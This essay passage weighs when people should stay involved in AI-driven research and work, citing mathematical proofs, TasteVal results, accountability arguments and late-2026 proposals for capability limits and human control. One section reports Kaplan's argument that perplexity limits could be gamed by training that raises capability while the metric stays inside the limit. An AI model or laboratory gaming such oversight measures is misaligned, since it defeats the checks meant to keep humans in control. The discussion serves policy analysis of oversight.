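Google DeepMind's results come closer to a comparison. In December, the company posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about algebraic objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* reports that a system of AI agents called Cogentic made both the first discovery and the later advances, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A week earlier, the same system had produced six papers on subjects including factoring and game theory. *Google's Cogentic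 AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed only the initial prompt to those six.

So Cogentic can make discoveries with or without a mathematician's guidance. But it worked on different problems in the two cases, and Google may have assigned Pagano to the one where the agents most needed help, or to one that Pagano liked. The papers also don't show how many problems went unsolved in each case.

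The clearest case of discovery without guidance is an algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem about whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions. Most computer scientists believed that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of values. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a faster method. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and according to the paper's label, people understand "some parts" of it.

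One such case is enough to refute the claim that AI always needs a person to steer it towards an important discovery, but it doesn't show that steering is useless. A mathematician might have helped the model reach the algorithm sooner, or steered it away from an approach that looked hopeless.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a more systematic comparison, and its results are more troubling for collaboration. It tests research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill should have mattered little. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, so it needed roughly 43 hours of computing for every 100 the best expert needed.

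Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, they matched the best experts less than four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score. Choosing experiments is one of the jobs that advocates of collaboration, from Licklider onwards, have usually assigned to people. Co-improvement depends on people and AI being good at different parts of research, and TasteVal suggests that one of these differences is disappearing.

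TasteVal still measures only H and A. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might have chosen better experiments than either did alone, or might have overruled the model's good choices. Teams in published experiments do worse on average than their better member, so the second outcome would not be surprising. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so the results do not show whether a model would have chosen problems worth solving.

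### Why mathematics may be a special case

People can leave an AI alone with a mathematical problem partly because a computer can check the answer. Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs then confirmed that every step was valid. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two other programs confirmed that Alpöge and Claude had proved exactly that statement, so people needed to understand the statement but not the proof.

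Marcus points out that medicine, biology and business have nothing like this. Their results are harder to check, and a person who slows the AI down may be the only check there is. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 100 research papers in 228 hours. A reviewer who read one paper per working day would need 20 weeks to read them all. Papers would come out faster without the reviewer, but nobody would know which to believe.

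Kong and colleagues conclude that collaboration under human control is the most credible way to use AI in research. Their survey, which covers work up to June 2026, found that AI is weak at genuinely novel ideas. Results from that autumn have made this finding outdated, at least in mathematics. The survey's other main finding, that AI produces plausible results faster than anyone can verify them, is more likely to last. But it supports better checking, which humans need not do themselves. For example, if laboratories automate the experiments that test a new material, they will need human reviewers less.

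### Deciding what is worth doing

A person may belong in the work because they improve the result (performance), or because people have a right to decide or to hold someone responsible (legitimacy). If an AI made better parole decisions than any judge, performance would no longer be a reason to keep the judge, but a prisoner could still reasonably insist on a decision by a person who answers to the public.

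The claim that people must decide what AI should work on rests on both kinds of reason. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026) argues that people acquire the judgment to set goals through continuous contact with the work. If people choose better goals than AI does, that is a performance reason, and it could disappear as models improve. But people also have to live with the consequences of a goal, which gives them a claim to choose it even if an AI would choose better.

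The speed objection does little to weaken this reason, because choosing a goal can take very little time. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in theoretical physics that seemed out of reach. He knew from experience that such problems were hard, but Claude solved it within a month. Choosing the problem was a human contribution, but if people contribute only a challenge, they are customers rather than collaborators. Closer involvement makes sense when people are likely to change the goal as they learn more.

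Sometimes the goal is for a person to understand something. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the point of mathematics, and greeted the proof with "Now the work on RH can begin." The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had started that work within a day. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offers a 265-page draft guide written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 statements in more familiar mathematics but does not yet prove them.

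If the goal is for people to understand a proof, no AI can achieve it without them, however fast it becomes. The same is true of teaching a child to read. This is a lasting reason to build AI that explains things well, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Thinking Machines also argues that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. A shopkeeper who rearranges a display draws on experience of that street and those customers, which changes every week. The company borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because no planner, however intelligent, can collect such knowledge. The company accepts that chess and mathematics are exceptions, because the goal is fixed and the rules are the same everywhere.

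This is a performance reason, and it explains why AI can be superhuman at mathematics and still stock the wrong umbrellas. It also fits the experiments with radiologists and programmers, who knew things that the AI did not. A person is worth waiting for when:

value of what the person adds > cost of the person's time + cost of the delay

If a shopkeeper can spend ten minutes improving the week's orders by $200, and the time and delay cost $20, the shop should wait for the shopkeeper's changes. In share trading, a ten-second delay could cost more than any advice is worth.

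However, Hayek's argument that this knowledge comes from doing the work doesn't show that a person has to do it. An AI that ran the shop for a year, with cameras and sales records, would gain its own local knowledge. It would miss what customers tell the shopkeeper at a school concert, but might notice patterns the shopkeeper had missed.

Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for customising models, makes this problem worse, because a model that has learned what an organisation's staff know may leave them with less to add. The company replies that the knowledge keeps changing, so the training never ends. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on an automated production line so that people would keep developing the skills to teach the machines. The example is plausible but old, and Toyota's machines could not learn the way current models can.

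Local knowledge is therefore a good reason for collaboration now, and it will probably remain one for longer in a kitchen than in an office where software already records most of the work. How long it lasts depends on whether and when AI can gather the knowledge more easily than people can supply it.

### Someone has to answer for the result

When an AI does harm, the victim needs someone who can explain what happened, pay compensation or lose a licence. This reason for keeping people involved is mainly about legitimacy, and it does not weaken as the AI becomes more accurate. A patient harmed by a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has as much claim to an answer as one harmed by a less accurate system.

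But a person can be accountable for work without taking part in it. Employers are often liable for what their employees do, even when they don't supervise every action, and manufacturers are often liable for products made on automated lines. A law could similarly make a company liable for its AI agents and let it decide whether human involvement was worth the cost. A company that had to pay the full cost of mistakes would have a good reason to keep people involved wherever they prevented enough mistakes.

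Requiring a named person to approve each decision can be worse than holding the company liable. If the AI works too fast for that person to check, they take the blame for mistakes they had no real chance to catch, and the company gets an easy defence. Accountability supports collaboration only where the person has the time, knowledge and authority to change the result.

Mathematicians argued about a version of this after Alpöge's announcement. Persiflage quotes the mathematician Brian Conrad, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, since Alpöge was not claiming credit for the proof in the traditional sense, and throwing it away would have helped nobody. The Lean and Mathlib communities took responsibility for the narrower claim that the proof is correct, and explained how anyone could check it. Mathematicians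 could take responsibility for a proof's correctness without fully understanding it because they had reliable checkers. But a court that sends someone to prison has to give reasons, and agreement among several programs would not be an adequate one.

### Keeping a role by agreement

People can also decide to keep a role for themselves even though the work suffers, as chess players did long ago. Engines play far better than grandmasters, but tournament rules forbid players from consulting them. These rules hold because the organisers control the tournament and spectators prefer to watch people play. Few people have a similar preference for humans handling their insurance claims.

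In November 2026, OpenAI and the British government proposed agreements on a much larger scale. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

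Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. A model that always gives the correct word or fragment a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a value that models could not go below without new safeguards.

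In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A laboratory could stop improving a model's text prediction but keep training it to complete tasks, making it more capable while its perplexity stayed within the limit. The limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that most often leaves people out.

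On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

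Neither proposal would require collaboration. Limits on ability would slow the growth of A, which could lengthen the period in which people still improve the result, the "interim" that Licklider wanted to use. But a company could still automate every job that a model within the limits could do. Human control matters for legitimacy as well as safety, but people can exercise it from outside the work, by setting rules and keeping the power to stop the system. OpenAI's stated aim of having AI do research "in tandem" with its staff goes further than either proposal, but it is one company's aim.

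### Can the priority hold without coordination?

Companies will keep people without any agreement to do so where people improve the result by more than they cost, or where customers will pay for a human doctor or teacher. Coordination is necessary where keeping people is better for society but costs each company money.

Suppose two competing firms each decide whether to keep people involved. The table shows one firm's profit in invented units, and the other firm faces the same choice.

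| | Rival keeps people | Rival removes people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people | 10 | 4 |
| Firm removes people | 14 | 7 |

Each firm earns more by removing people, whatever its rival does. But if both remove people, they earn 7 each instead of 10, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers while both pay for more accidents. A fine of more than 4 for removing people would make it more profitable for both to keep them. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed 8.

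The table leaves out customers, who gain when both firms cut their prices. If their savings are larger than the harm from accidents and lost work, an agreement to keep people involved would protect the two firms at everyone else's expense. A government should therefore ask what the human role protects before requiring it. The case for requiring it is much stronger for decisions about prison or war than for processing invoices.

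The number of parties that must agree to keep people involved depends on who is competing. One country can require a doctor's involvement in emergency care without losing much business to hospitals abroad. But if it required programmers to work on every piece of software, its companies might buy software from elsewhere. Limits are harder still to maintain in military competition. Branwen describes how the US military insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

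An agreement also has to distinguish a person who is really involved from one who only clicks "approve". Inspectors could plant known mistakes and count how many the person caught, as Anthropic did when it showed dangerous commands to its testers. A government could order such tests at home, but it would need another country's consent to run them in that country's laboratories or armed forces.
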